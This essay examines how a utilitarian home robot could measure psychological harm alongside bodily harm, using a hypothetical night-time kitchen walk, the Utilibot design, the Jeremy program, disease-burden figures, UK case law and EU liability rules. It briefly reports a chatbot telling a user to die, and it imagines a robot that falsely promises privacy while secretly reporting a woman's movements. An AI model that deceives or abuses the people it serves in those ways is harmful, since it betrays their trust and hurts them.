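# Psychological Harm in a Robot's Utilitarian Calculations

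## Harm, welfare and a robot that calculates

A utilitarian robot is a machine, real or proposed, that estimates how much good and harm each of its possible actions would do to people and chooses the one with the best total. Philosophers and engineers discuss such designs under the name of machine ethics, and one of them, the Utilibot, is a proposal for the home. Such a robot needs harm to be expressed in a form it can use in calculations. Bodily harm, meaning injury, illness or death, seems easier to express this way than psychological harm, which is a worsening of a person's mental state or functioning. Psychological harm includes both distress, an unpleasant state that passes without lasting loss of function, and psychological injury, a lasting loss of mental functioning. Operationalising either means turning it into something that people or machines can observe, measure and use in a calculation.

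### A walk to the kitchen

Suppose an 80-year-old woman fell a few weeks ago. At two in the morning, she gets up and starts walking to the kitchen without her walking frame while her daughter sleeps in the next room. A home robot in the hallway detects her movement. It can warn her, wake her daughter, block the doorway, or do nothing.

If the robot does nothing, the woman spends the night as she chose, but she faces the risk of a second fall alone. A fall could break her hip and could also leave her afraid to walk at all. A spoken warning may send her back for the frame, but a voice from a dark hallway is frightening, and a startled person can lose her balance. If the robot wakes the daughter, the woman has an arm to lean on, but the daughter loses sleep, and it is undignified for a grown woman to have her child fetch her out of her own kitchen. Blocking the doorway probably does most to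 prevent a fall in the kitchen, unless she tries to push past. It also shuts her out of a room in her own house, and if it happens every night, she may stop getting out of bed or stop thinking of the house as hers.

Every option, then, trades a chance of bodily harm against fear, humiliation or lost independence.

### What utilitarianism asks of the robot

Utilitarianism is the family of moral theories on which right and wrong ultimately depend on welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, gives the most direct version: an act is right if nothing else the agent could have done would have led to more overall well-being, and wrong otherwise. He suggests listing the available acts, picturing the whole world that would follow from each, and ranking those worlds by the well-being they contain. The act that leads to the top world is obligatory,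 and if several tie, any of them is right.

The well-being of a world is the sum of the well-being of every being in it capable of well-being, so the ranking includes the daughter's disturbed sleep as well as her mother's hip. The ranking depends only on well-being, so if the woman told the robot last week to keep out of her way, that instruction matters only for how ignoring it would affect her or someone else.

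The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. One claim is that pleasure is the only good, and another is that the total good matters rather than the average per person. A designer can therefore have a robot add up what is good for people while rejecting Bentham's view that only pleasure is good.

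Grau (2010), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, observes that Bentham's "hedonic calculus" turns the question of right and wrong into a numerical one, which appeals to engineers who write programs. Utilitarians disagree, though, about what the numbers should represent.

### Three accounts of welfare

Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) divides theories of welfare into three kinds, and philosophers still use this division. Two additions to the kitchen scene show how the theories differ. In the first, the daughter, awake for the third time that week, snaps that her mother is a burden, and the remark hurts. In the second, the robot tells the mother that it keeps her night walks private, but it reports each one to her daughter, and the mother never finds out.

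On hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Bentham measured an experience mainly by its intensity and duration, so the harm of the insult depends on how much it hurts the woman and for how long. The secret reports do not harm her, because they never affect her experience. If the false assurance helps her sleep, the deception even benefits her. Parfit describes a refinement, Preference-Hedonism, on which one state of mind is better than another if the person prefers it. His example is Freud, who near the end of his life refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A robot that measured Freud's welfare by his visible pain would have misjudged which state was better for him. But Preference-Hedonism still counts only what a person can notice in her own experience, so it also implies that the secret reports do not harm the woman.

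Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, this account is now dominant because of economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences because choices reveal them. The insult is bad for the woman because she wants not to hear such things from her daughter and not to feel as she now does. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, which counts all of a person's desires about her own life, the deception is also bad for her, even though she doesn't know about it, because she wants the people and machines around her not to deceive her.

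Parfit also shows the problem with adding up a person's fulfilled desires. In his example, someone injects you with a drug that brings no pleasure but creates an intense desire for another dose every morning, and you have a lifetime's supply. Each morning adds another strong desire that is promptly fulfilled, so the total rises, yet hardly anyone would welcome the injection. Parfit proposes counting only global preferences, which are about one's life, or some part of it, as a whole. A home robot could raise its score in the same way as the drug, by making the woman dependent on its help and then supplying that help.

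According to objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of the bad things include being deceived and being deprived of liberty or dignity. On this view, the secret reports directly reduce the woman's welfare. The insult does too, because it slights her dignity as well as causing pain, and so does the blocked doorway, even if she doesn't mind and goes back to bed. List theorists hold that she does not want to be deceived because deception is bad for her, whereas Success Theorists hold that it is bad for her because she does not want it. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, makes the same point as the list theorists about betrayal. He argues that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, rather than betrayal being bad because discovering it makes us unhappy.

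Someone might worry that a robot with a list of what is good for people would force it on them. The survey of well-being in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. First, autonomy can itself be on the list. Second, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so one can combine a demanding list with a strict ban on interference. Only the first reply is available to a utilitarian robot. It adds up whatever is on its list, so how much it protects the woman's liberty depends on the number somebody has assigned to that liberty.

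Philosophers still disagree about which account is right. The usual argument against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked, though the events in them would not be real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, and desire and list theorists conclude that more than experience matters. Hedonists answer that this reluctance may be a useful habit of mind but not an accurate guide to welfare. A related thought experiment compares two businessmen whose lives feel equally happy, but one of them is deceived about much that matters to him. People usually prefer the undeceived life. *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* argues that structural problems in the comparison make it unreliable evidence about well-being.

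Designing a robot to count psychological harm does not require settling all of this dispute, since an insult that hurts is a harm on all three accounts. The undiscovered deception worsens no mental state, so it is not a psychological harm, even though desire and list theorists count it as a loss of welfare. A robot that detected psychological harm flawlessly would still miss it. Nagel describes an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant, whose remaining desires a custodian can satisfy. The man feels no distress, but most people would regard his condition as a severe misfortune. A robot that recorded only distress would miss this misfortune, which is a good reason to include loss of functioning in the definition of psychological harm.

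### The sum

Eggleston's ranking compares the worlds that acts would actually produce. A robot in a hallway cannot foresee those worlds and has to work with chances. For each action it can calculate an expected utility:

EU(a) = Σᵢ Σₒ P(o | a) × uᵢ(o)

The letter a stands for an action, such as blocking the doorway, and o for one of its possible outcomes, such as "she falls" or "she goes back to bed angry". P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the robot takes that action. The letter i stands for a person, and uᵢ(o) is the outcome's utility for that person, a number that represents her welfare and is negative if the outcome is bad for her. The inner sum, over o, multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to give one person's expected utility. The outer sum, over i, adds the expected utilities of all the people. The robot then takes the action with the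 highest EU.

In the kitchen example, using invented figures, suppose a fall counts as −100 for the woman. For simplicity, suppose also that the psychological effects of each action are certain.

| Action | Chance of a fall | Expected bodily harm | Psychological harm to the woman | Psychological harm to the daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Warn her | 3% | −3 | −0.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
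| Wake the daughter | 2% | −2 | −2 | −1 | −5 |
| Block the doorway | 1% | −1 | −6 | 0 | −7 |

A robot that counted only bodily harm would block the doorway. With the psychological columns included, blocking becomes the worst choice and the warning the best. But if every psychological figure is divided by four, blocking is again the best choice, at −2.5, against −2.75 for waking the daughter and about −3.1 for the warning. So the robot's number for humiliation has to be roughly right relative to its number for a fall.

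Probability and utility trade off against each other in a utilitarian calculation. In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, a robot rescues the detective Del Spooner, who has a 45% chance of survival, and leaves a girl whose chance is 11%. Grau points out that a better utilitarian might have tried to save the girl, who had more years ahead of her and perhaps more people to mourn her. At those odds, her survival would have to be worth a little over four times as much as his to justify that choice.

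The outer sum also assumes that everyone's utilities are on the same scale. When the woman can have only one of two things, her choice shows which she wants more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on consequentialism explains that this kind of test cannot settle whether her wish for privacy is stronger than her daughter's wish for an unbroken night, because the two may choose differently.

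### A standard and a procedure

A person can accept that the best act is the one with the best consequences and still doubt that an agent should calculate them. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) distinguished an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions. Critics had argued that utilitarianism fails because it is hard to apply in concrete situations, and Bales replied that such arguments confuse the two. If the woman reaches the kitchen before the robot finishes calculating, that counts against calculation as a way of deciding, but it does not show that some other outcome would have been better.

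In the simplest form of the theory, according to *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, the best consequences are the criterion of right action, and calculating expected value is the everyday method of finding it. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should instead prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules, though he adds that this can be problematic if they deny rules any part in the criterion itself. A home robot that follows rules might have instructions to turn on the lights, speak quietly and never bar a door. It would not calculate at night, because its designers would have done so beforehand, or guessed. To prefer that rule about doors to one that permits blocking, they would still need some view of how bad a barred door is compared with a fall. The designers would therefore have to operationalise harm instead of the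 robot, with more time but less information about this particular woman.

Another objection is that the robot should not calculate at all. Grau interprets Spooner's anger in the film as anger that the robot weighed him against the child at all. The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly complained that a man who saves his wife only after satisfying himself that morality permits it has "one thought too many". Grau notes that switching to rules does not answer Williams, who objects to the utilitarian's justification and not to the moment of decision. But Grau doubts that the objection is strong against machines, since a designer can build a robot without the personal attachments that impartial reasoning would violate.

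### What operationalising harm requires

Whether the calculation happens at night or at the design stage, someone has to define harm, provide ways to detect and predict it, and choose a common unit for measuring it.

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics is the best-known rule that leaves "harm" undefined. Under it, a robot "may not injure a human being" or, through inaction, "allow a human being ...". Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, calls the definition of injury and harm "particularly problematic". He adds that a robot with any awareness of human feelings would have to include psychological harm, as the mind-reading robot does in Asimov's story "Liar!". In the kitchen case, a definition has to specify whether a moment's fright counts as harm, and whether to compare the woman's condition with her state before she got up or with the state she would have been in had the robot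 stayed still.

Even a clear definition of psychological harm may describe something that no sensor can detect. A camera can show that the woman is on the floor, but if she doesn't answer when the robot speaks to her, she may be humiliated, half asleep, or concentrating on her feet.

The formula also requires probabilities before anyone acts, so the robot cannot rely on detecting reactions. It has to estimate how this woman will react if it blocks her way tonight, and how a month of such nights would affect her. She might be furious, or she might be relieved that something is watching, in which case blocking her way would be a benefit.

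Harms are easiest to measure in a common unit when they are alike. In Asimov's first robot story, as Clarke recounts it, the robot Robbie saves a little girl from being mown down by a tractor by snatching her up at full speed, which knocks the breath out of her. Both harms are bodily, and it is obvious without a scale which is worse. The order is not as obvious for a broken hip and a humiliating night. In the kitchen example, with its invented figures, changing only the exchange rate between those two harms was enough to put the robot back in the doorway.

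## A proposed utilitarian robot and its scale of bodily health

The Utilibot is a design for a home robot that would do chores, monitor its user's health and take whatever action has the highest expected utility for that person. Cloos (2005) proposed it in *The Utilibot Project*, partly because 12 million nonfatal accidental injuries already happened in American homes each year, and a robot that mops floors, boils water and sprays cleaning fluid could cause more.

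Cloos quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who admitted that robots cannot obey Asimov's laws because nobody can build one perceptive enough to apply abstract concepts such as "injury" and "harm" to real situations. Cloos concludes that designers have to make those concepts quantifiable. He defines well-being as how fully a person functions, and for the first version, Utilibot 1.0, he narrows this to physical functioning as shown by vital signs. The user wears a wireless monitor, developed by NASA, that transmits an electrocardiogram (ECG, the electrical trace of the heart), blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. The user also fills in a long medical questionnaire, and the robot briefly monitors the vital signs to establish a baseline for judging the person's later condition.

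Version 1.0 monitors one person in a laboratory home full of sensors. Its utilitarian total therefore has only one person in it.

### From a sensor reading to an ambulance

The robot's decision software, the Wellnet, has four modules. Suppose the robot's user is having a stroke in his living room. Cloos describes what each module would do in such a case but gives few numbers, so the numbers below are invented unless attributed to him.

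The user network estimates the man's health. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each link has a probability. High blood pressure, diabetes and an earlier stroke raise the probability of a stroke, and a stroke makes numbness and certain ECG changes more likely. Designers take the probabilities from experts and medical statistics and adjust them to the user. According to figures Cloos cites, someone whose blood pressure is chronically 160/95 or higher has four times the normal risk of stroke. Suppose this man's chance of having a stroke at any given moment is 1 in 1,000. The monitor then transmits an ECG pattern that is 50 times as common during a stroke as at other times, and he tells the robot that his arm is numb, a symptom 20 times as common during a stroke. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, the odds of a stroke rise a thousandfold, from 999 to 1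 against to about even.

The network repeats this estimate at every time step. An algorithm called a particle filter keeps many guesses about the man's condition, moves each one forward by one step, and favours those that fit the new readings. The robot can also run the same model beyond the latest readings to estimate his likely next state.

The environment network models the house, much as the user network models the body. It holds information about poisons, gases, sharp objects and appliances, and maps where injuries are likely. If the robot has just mopped the kitchen, the map shows a raised probability of a fall there, which matters if the man staggers in for a glass of water. On an ordinary day, the same probability affects when the robot mops. Cloos wants the robot to learn when its user walks through the kitchen, check the user's electronic calendar and, if still unsure, ask whether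 he will go in there within the next twenty minutes.

The decision network combines these estimates with a list of possible actions and assigns a utility to each outcome. For a stroke, Cloos lists calling the emergency services, sending them the vital signs, and giving oxygen and a chewable aspirin. He calls these actions "non-threatening", but aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, so doctors scan the brain before giving it. The network would need separate outcomes for strokes caused by bleeding and strokes caused by a blockage.

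On the Utilibot's scale, death counts as −1000. Suppose that an untreated stroke counts as −900 and a promptly treated one as −300. If the chance of a stroke is 50%, calling an ambulance raises the man's expected utility by 0.5 × 600 = 300 points. Even if the chance is only 1%, calling still gains 6 points, because a false alarm barely changes anybody's vital signs. Version 1.0 leaves out the reasons not to call, which are the fright of finding paramedics at the door, the embarrassment in front of the neighbours, and the other patients who need the ambulance. If a false alarm lowered utility by 20 points, the robot would call only when the chance of a stroke was above about 3%. So even a robot built purely for medical emergencies needs either a number for psychological harm or a designer's rule to use instead.

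The fourth module, the Wellnet Planner, deals with sequences of actions. The robot has to find the man, reach a phone and fetch the oxygen, and each step affects what it can do next. The planner treats this as a Markov decision process, a model in which the robot moves between states with known probabilities and collects a reward, positive or negative, in each. The standard equation for the long-term value of a state is:

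U(s) = R(s) + γ × maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) × U(s′)

R(s) is the immediate reward for being in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to a next state s′. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An algorithm called policy iteration starts with a plan that assigns an action to every state, calculates the long-term values under that plan, changes any action that could be improved, and repeats until nothing changes. In an emergency, Cloos assigns a high reward to finding the phone or the person and a heavily negative one to every other state, so the quickest route has the highest total reward. By choosing these rewards, the designers decide how the robot trades speed against safety.

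Planning ahead in this way can produce actions that people find repellent. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) gives the example of a robot that has enough power to revive somebody but not to get back to its charging station afterwards. Reviving this person would prevent it from reviving others later, so a planner that adds up expected rescues may send it to recharge instead. Some ethicists would say that the life at stake now comes first. The paper argues that even those who disagree would probably not want such a robot, mainly because people who saw it turn around and leave would lose their trust in it. A utilitarian can correctly reply that lost trust is a consequence and belongs in the sum, but the planner would then need a reward for trust, which a reward based on vital signs does not include.

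### The charge of intractability

Critics of utilitarian machines argued that no computer could work out all the consequences of every action for everyone affected, for all time. Others objected that act utilitarianism requires an agent to do what will actually have the best consequences, which would take omniscience. Cloos answers both objections with Bales's distinction between a standard for judging actions and a procedure for choosing them. Cloos says most utilitarians use utility only as the standard, so a robot can have a separate procedure. He chooses decision theory, which needs only probabilities and utilities.

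This resolves the problem of omniscience, since a robot that maximises expected utility can work correctly and still produce a bad outcome. It helps less with intractability, because the procedure Cloos picks is itself a calculation over outcomes, and he concedes that their number grows exponentially. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person and a house give more than a million combinations. Finding a policy for all of them is hard whether the calculation is called a standard or a procedure.

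Cloos keeps the problem manageable by limiting Version 1.0 to one user, a few medical emergencies and three chores: mopping the floor, making tea and cleaning the countertop. He also groups outcomes by their attributes, so that designers can score each attribute once and combine the scores instead of scoring every combination. The damage from repeated strokes, for instance, is added up. These simplifications are reasonable for a stroke, where the most important consequences are quick and physical. They suit the barred kitchen door less well, because most of the harm there would build up over months, and a humiliation on top of an insult may hurt more than the sum of the two.

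### What vital signs fix, and what they leave open

The Utilibot's scale runs from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. For example, if a body temperature above 108°F (42°C) is fatal, then 108°F and anything higher gets −1000, while 104°F (40°C), a high but not fatal fever, "may receive" −800. Cloos defends the scale in one sentence: "We avoid arbitrariness because vital sign values are species-specific". He gives the optimal blood pressure of 120/80 as an example.

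The claim holds for the ends of the scale at most. If utility fell in a straight line from +1000 at a normal 98.6°F to −1000 at 108°F, a fever of 104°F would score about −150. Cloos's −800 therefore reflects a judgement that such a fever is much closer to death than to health. A gamble with a 90% chance of death and a 10% chance of perfect vital signs has the same expected utility as the fever, since 0.9 × (−1000) + 0.1 × 1000 = −800. A robot using these figures would therefore prefer a treatment that cured 11% of patients and killed the other 89% to leaving the fever alone. Cloos offers −800 only as an illustration, and a designer could pick a more sensible figure, but could not read it off a thermometer. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), which discusses the Utilibot, objects to utilitarianism as a robot's only decision mechanism on similar grounds, because utilitarianism assumes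 that a single number can represent any outcome, although there is no clear or agreed method for arriving at that number.

Still, designers can use medical records to check whether they have set the optimum for a vital sign correctly. Doctors regard a blood pressure near 120/80 as healthy because people who have it suffer fewer strokes and heart attacks than people with much higher readings.

Grief has no standard optimum comparable to a blood pressure of 120/80. When a woman's husband dies, the best amount of grief for her is presumably above zero, but how much is too much seems to depend on what the marriage was like and what she has left. Fear is useful on a wet floor, where a person without any may walk too fast. Shame is harder still, because somebody has to judge what the person did, and no fact about the human species settles that. A woman whose daughter fetches her out of her own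 kitchen has done nothing wrong, so any shame she feels is too much. If her son has been stealing from her and feels only slightly ashamed, he may be feeling too little.

Healthy vital signs also depend on circumstances. A heart rate of 150 is normal for someone running upstairs but alarming for someone lying in bed. A physiologist can explain the difference by how much blood the runner's muscles need. To explain grief in the same way, psychologists would have to know what grief is for and how much of it a particular loss requires, and people disagree about both. Psychologists could ask a thousand widows how much they grieve after six months, but the average may not be good for any of them.

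Shame also has no clear lower end for the scale. A higher temperature can do no further harm after death, but shame has no comparable limit, so −1000 on a shame scale would mean whatever its designer decided.

Utilibot 1.0 would detect fear or shame only through changes in the body, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure, which climbing stairs also causes. If it were in the hallway at two in the morning and could block the kitchen door, it would be close to the robot that counts only bodily harm, which blocks the door under the figures invented for that case.

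### Pleasure, pain and a second person

Cloos intended a later version, Utilibot 2.0, to include psychological experience in well-being as well as bodily health. Utility would follow Bentham's standard of pleasure and pain. Cloos would measure these by how good or bad an outcome feels while a person lives through it, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls experienced utility. Users would also describe their health as they experience it in a questionnaire such as the RAND 36-item health survey. The robot would suggest exercise, read e-books and act as a "reflective listener" with whom the user could talk through thoughts and feelings.

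Version 2.0 would also change the planner. In Version 1.0, the planner assumes that the robot can fully observe the states that matter. The new planner would use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the robot assigns a probability to each possible state. The robot could then act while unsure of someone's mental state, giving, say, a 60% chance that a woman is humiliated and a 40% chance that she is half asleep. But it would still need to know how likely a humiliated woman is to fall silent and how likely a sleepy one is, and Cloos does not say where those probabilities would come from.

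Cloos's sketch of version 2.0 is only two paragraphs long and omits most of what a designer would need. The RAND survey's questions about mood cover the past four weeks, so they cannot measure how someone feels tonight about a barred door. Experienced utility would be suitable for that, but somebody would have to record it moment by moment, and the paper describes no way of doing so. The paper also does not explain how to convert either measure into points on the scale from −1000 to +1000. Health economists derive weights from questionnaires like the RAND survey by asking people to choose between states of health, but he does not mention such a step. Without one, the robot cannot compare a month of low mood with a fever of 104°F. The network of causes would also need new links. Version 1.0 can take the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure from medical statistics, but version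 2.0 would need the probability that a barred door would humiliate this particular woman.

Utilibot 3.0 would take a second person into account, because so much of human happiness depends on social relations. Cloos proposes game theory for this version, since the robot would have to deal with more than one agent. Game theory analyses how people with their own aims respond to one another, so it might help predict whether a mother and daughter will quarrel. It does not determine how to weigh the mother's dignity against an hour of the daughter's sleep. The daughter enters the calculation only in this version, which Cloos covers in one paragraph.

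Cloos reports no prototype of any version. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 ethical machines, including the Utilibot. They write that it seems to be "a realistic thought experiment" made up of features that earlier research suggested. They list no evaluation of it, and neither paper suggests that anyone built one. Researchers have tested some later robots that choose actions by their consequences. In one group of experiments that Tolmeijer and colleagues summarise, a robot had to stop a human, played by another robot, from falling into a hole. One system based on that work added up the unethical outcomes and minimised the number of people harmed. A fall is a bodily harm that a robot can predict from position and speed, so these tests avoid the difficulties that Cloos postponed to version 2.0.

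### Jeremy's arithmetic

An earlier program named after Bentham deals with feelings from the start. Jeremy implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, which, as Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, defines it, judges acts solely by their pleasure minus pain. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain how the program works. The user types in a possible action and the name of a person it affects. The user then picks one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood, and repeats this for every person and every action. Jeremy then calculates:

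Net pleasure(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ(a) × lᵢ(a)

Here pᵢ(a), the pleasure that action a would give person i, can be 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2. Its likelihood, lᵢ(a), is 0.8 for "very likely", 0.5 for "somewhat likely" or 0.2 for "not very likely". The program presents the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

For the woman on her way to the kitchen, a user might enter the following:

| Action | The woman | The daughter | Net pleasure |
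|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | A fall: −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | Distress at the fall: −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Warn her | A fright: −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wake the daughter | Embarrassment: −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | Lost sleep: −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Block the doorway | Humiliation: −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |

Jeremy would recommend the warning. If the user considers the fright "very likely" instead of "somewhat likely", the warning's score drops to −0.8 and ties with that of doing nothing.

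The example also shows how coarse the inputs are. A broken hip and a humiliating night both count as −2, because that is the lowest score on the scale. The lowest likelihood is 0.2, so a 5% chance of a fall counts as 20%. Each person gets only one estimate per action, so the risk of a fall after a warning cannot be entered separately. The formula also has no term for duration, which Bentham included, so a minute's fright and a year's fear of walking could receive the same score. A designer could fix these problems with finer scales and more inputs, but the user would then have to supply more numbers and estimate them more precisely.

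Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of such a program, given the same data a human being would need, could follow the theory at least as well as people do. It would calculate strictly where people only estimate, be impartial, and consider every possible action. They later replaced pleasure with a set of duties because most ethicists think hedonistic act utilitarianism can permit violations of individual rights, but they treat getting the data as a problem for their later programs too. One reason they give for building programs that advise people before any that act alone is that an adviser can ask its user for the information. The robot in the hallway has no user to tell it how humiliated the woman will be.

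## The case for counting psychological injury as harm

If a robot counts only bodily harm in its sum, it in effect gives humiliation a weight of zero. A designer might choose this because nobody can tell the robot how humiliated the woman will be, but the designer would need a reason to think that zero is closer to the truth than a rough guess.

### Why a broken hip is bad

Hedonism gives no reason to count bodily injury as harm but not psychological injury. For a hedonist, a broken hip is bad for a woman because it hurts, keeps her awake dreading the next fall, and stops her from enjoying her walk to the shops. If it caused her no suffering and took away no pleasure, it would not harm her at all. Bodily injury therefore matters largely because of the suffering it causes, and humiliation is suffering too. If an hour of shame feels as bad as an hour of hip pain, the two are equally harmful,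 and a robot that counts only the pain leaves out half of the harm.

Hedonists have to count even a moment's fright as a harm, though a small one. They have more trouble with psychological injury that doesn't feel bad. Nagel describes a man whose brain injury leaves him as contented as an infant. For a hedonist, the man has lost only the extra pleasure his old life would have given him.

Desire theorists think the broken hip is bad partly because the woman wants to walk, whether or not lying in bed upsets her. On this view, suffering is not the main reason injuries matter. But people also want to avoid distress, and give up other things to avoid it. If the woman left her walking frame by the bed because she hates being seen with it, she accepted a higher risk of falling to avoid embarrassment. A robot that gave embarrassment no weight would misrepresent what she wants. Some distress is welcome,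 however. A widow may want to spend the evening with photographs that make her cry, and on a desire theory a robot that hid the album would make her worse off.

An objective list can include bodily health in its own right, so a list theorist doesn't need suffering to explain why the hip matters. Suppose one woman's hip never heals and she spends her days in a chair, while another woman's hip heals but she is so afraid of falling that she does the same. Neither can get to her own kitchen, and it is hard to see why this loss would be bad for only one of them. List theorists therefore have good grounds for counting lasting losses of mental functioning as well as bodily ones. The case for counting all distress is weaker, because some list theorists may hold that remorse for a real wrong is not bad for the person who feels it.

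A badly estimated weight for psychological harm might do more damage than no weight at all. A robot that overestimated the fright of a spoken warning tenfold, for example, would let the woman walk on without warning her. But such errors can go either way, whereas a weight of zero always favours the action that best protects the body, which in the kitchen example is blocking the doorway.

### Mental disorder in health statistics

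People who care about health can see that mental disorders matter without a theory of welfare. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much healthy life people lose to each of 375 diseases and injuries. It measures this loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. For a condition that people live with, researchers multiply the number of cases by a health-state weight from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (a loss as bad as death). For a fatal condition, they add the years of life lost to early death.

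*Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) estimates that 1.17 billion people had a mental disorder in 2023. These disorders accounted for 171 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), with an uncertainty range of 127 to 228 million, or 6.1% of DALYs from all causes. Their share of years lived with disability, a measure that leaves out early deaths, was 17.3%, the largest of any broad group of conditions.

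The two percentages differ so much because the study attributes only 237 deaths to mental disorders, all from anorexia nervosa, and counts suicides separately, as injuries. That makes 6.1% too low, but it is also too high for the present purpose because it includes autism, attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and intellectual disability of unknown origin, which a frightening night does not cause. Without those three, mental disorders account for about 154 million DALYs, or 5.5% of the total. Anxiety and depressive disorders, which bad experiences can cause or worsen, account for about 111 million.

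These figures count against Cloos's first design, since a robot that judged well-being only by vital signs would miss the leading cause of disability. The weights draw on the public's judgments, not only psychiatrists' opinions. In surveys in nine countries and online, members of the public read short descriptions of two health states and chose the healthier one.

The figures cover mental disorders from every cause, so they do not show how much disorder a home robot would cause or prevent. They also count only people who meet the criteria for a diagnosis, which leaves out the distress of a humiliating night and any lasting fear of walking that is too mild to qualify as an anxiety disorder.

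### Psychiatric illness as bodily harm

Over three months in 1994, a man named Ireland repeatedly called three women, mostly at night, and stayed silent or breathed heavily when they answered. The next year, a man named Burstow spent eight months harassing a woman who had ended their relationship. He made silent and abusive calls, left offensive cards in her street, secretly photographed her and her family, and sent her a menacing note. She developed a severe depressive illness. Prosecutors charged both men under an 1861 statute that punishes "bodily harm", although neither had used physical violence while harassing the women.

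In *Regina v. Burstow, Regina v. Ireland* (1997), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, upheld both convictions. In the leading opinion, Lord Steyn conceded that the Victorian legislators would not have had psychiatric illness in mind. But he held that judges should read the statute in light of current science, and that "bodily harm" therefore includes "recognizable psychiatric illness".

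This threshold is high. Lord Steyn endorsed an earlier judgment, *Chan-Fook*, which excludes fear, distress and panic unless they are evidence of an identifiable clinical condition. The defendant in that case had locked in a suspected thief and questioned him aggressively. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, partly because no psychiatrist had given evidence about the suspected thief's mental state. In 2006 the same court kept the distinction between psychiatric injury and other states of mind. According to *R v D (2006)*, a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London solicitors, the judges thought that loosening it at all would make the law uncertain.

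One of Lord Steyn's reasons would justify a much lower threshold. He argued that neurotic illnesses affect the body's nervous system because emotions such as fear and anxiety are brain functions, but a moment's panic is a brain function too. The need for certainty better explains why the line falls at illness. The offences in these cases carry up to five years in prison, and people need to know in advance what they can be imprisoned for. British legislators have set a lower threshold where the penalty is lighter. Lord Steyn mentions a separate offence of persistently using the telephone to cause "annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety", for which the maximum sentence was six months. A robot deciding whether to speak to the woman is not imposing a sentence, so it can give a fright a small weight without first settling whether the fright is an illness.

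Robot manufacturers have a more direct reason to care about the law. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people for damage from a defective product, including software and AI systems, even if nobody was careless. The rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They are the first European product liability rules to mention psychological harm specifically, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). They could help claimants in Ireland, where, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape*, people have traditionally had limited success claiming for psychological harm alone.

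Article 6, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health" under personal injury. Under the preamble's stricter conditions, a doctor must have certified the damage, and it must affect the victim's general health and be serious enough that it could require therapy or medical treatment.

Suppose the robot bars the kitchen door every night for six months and the woman's doctor diagnoses depression. She can claim compensation if a court finds that the robot was defective and that the barred door caused her illness, but she cannot claim for a single humiliating night. Her distress could still increase the payment for a broken hip, because the directive covers pain and suffering that result from a recognised injury, as far as national law allows. She could not claim under these rules for the robot's secret reports to her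 daughter, since a breach of privacy does not trigger liability by itself, though other laws may protect her. A robot that counted only the harms its manufacturer might have to pay for under the directive would ignore most of the ways it could harm her.

### Safety engineers and the mind

Engineers have traditionally called a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of physical harm to people, property or the environment. They measure risk by combining a harm's likelihood and severity. They have considered mental states mostly because those states cause accidents, as when a cluttered cockpit display overloads a pilot. A robot that counts only bodily harm could treat fear the same way. It would avoid startling the woman because she might fall, but if she were sitting safely in a chair, it would count no harm in frightening her.

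In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue that safe AI should reduce psychological harm for its own sake, alongside physical harm. They cite Google's Gemini chatbot, which once told a user to die in response to a question about households led by grandparents. They also cite Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients. Researchers warned that if Dora took all the easy cases, clinicians would see only the difficult ones and might burn out sooner. A home robot could do the same to the daughter if it took over the tea and the conversation and left her with the quarrels.

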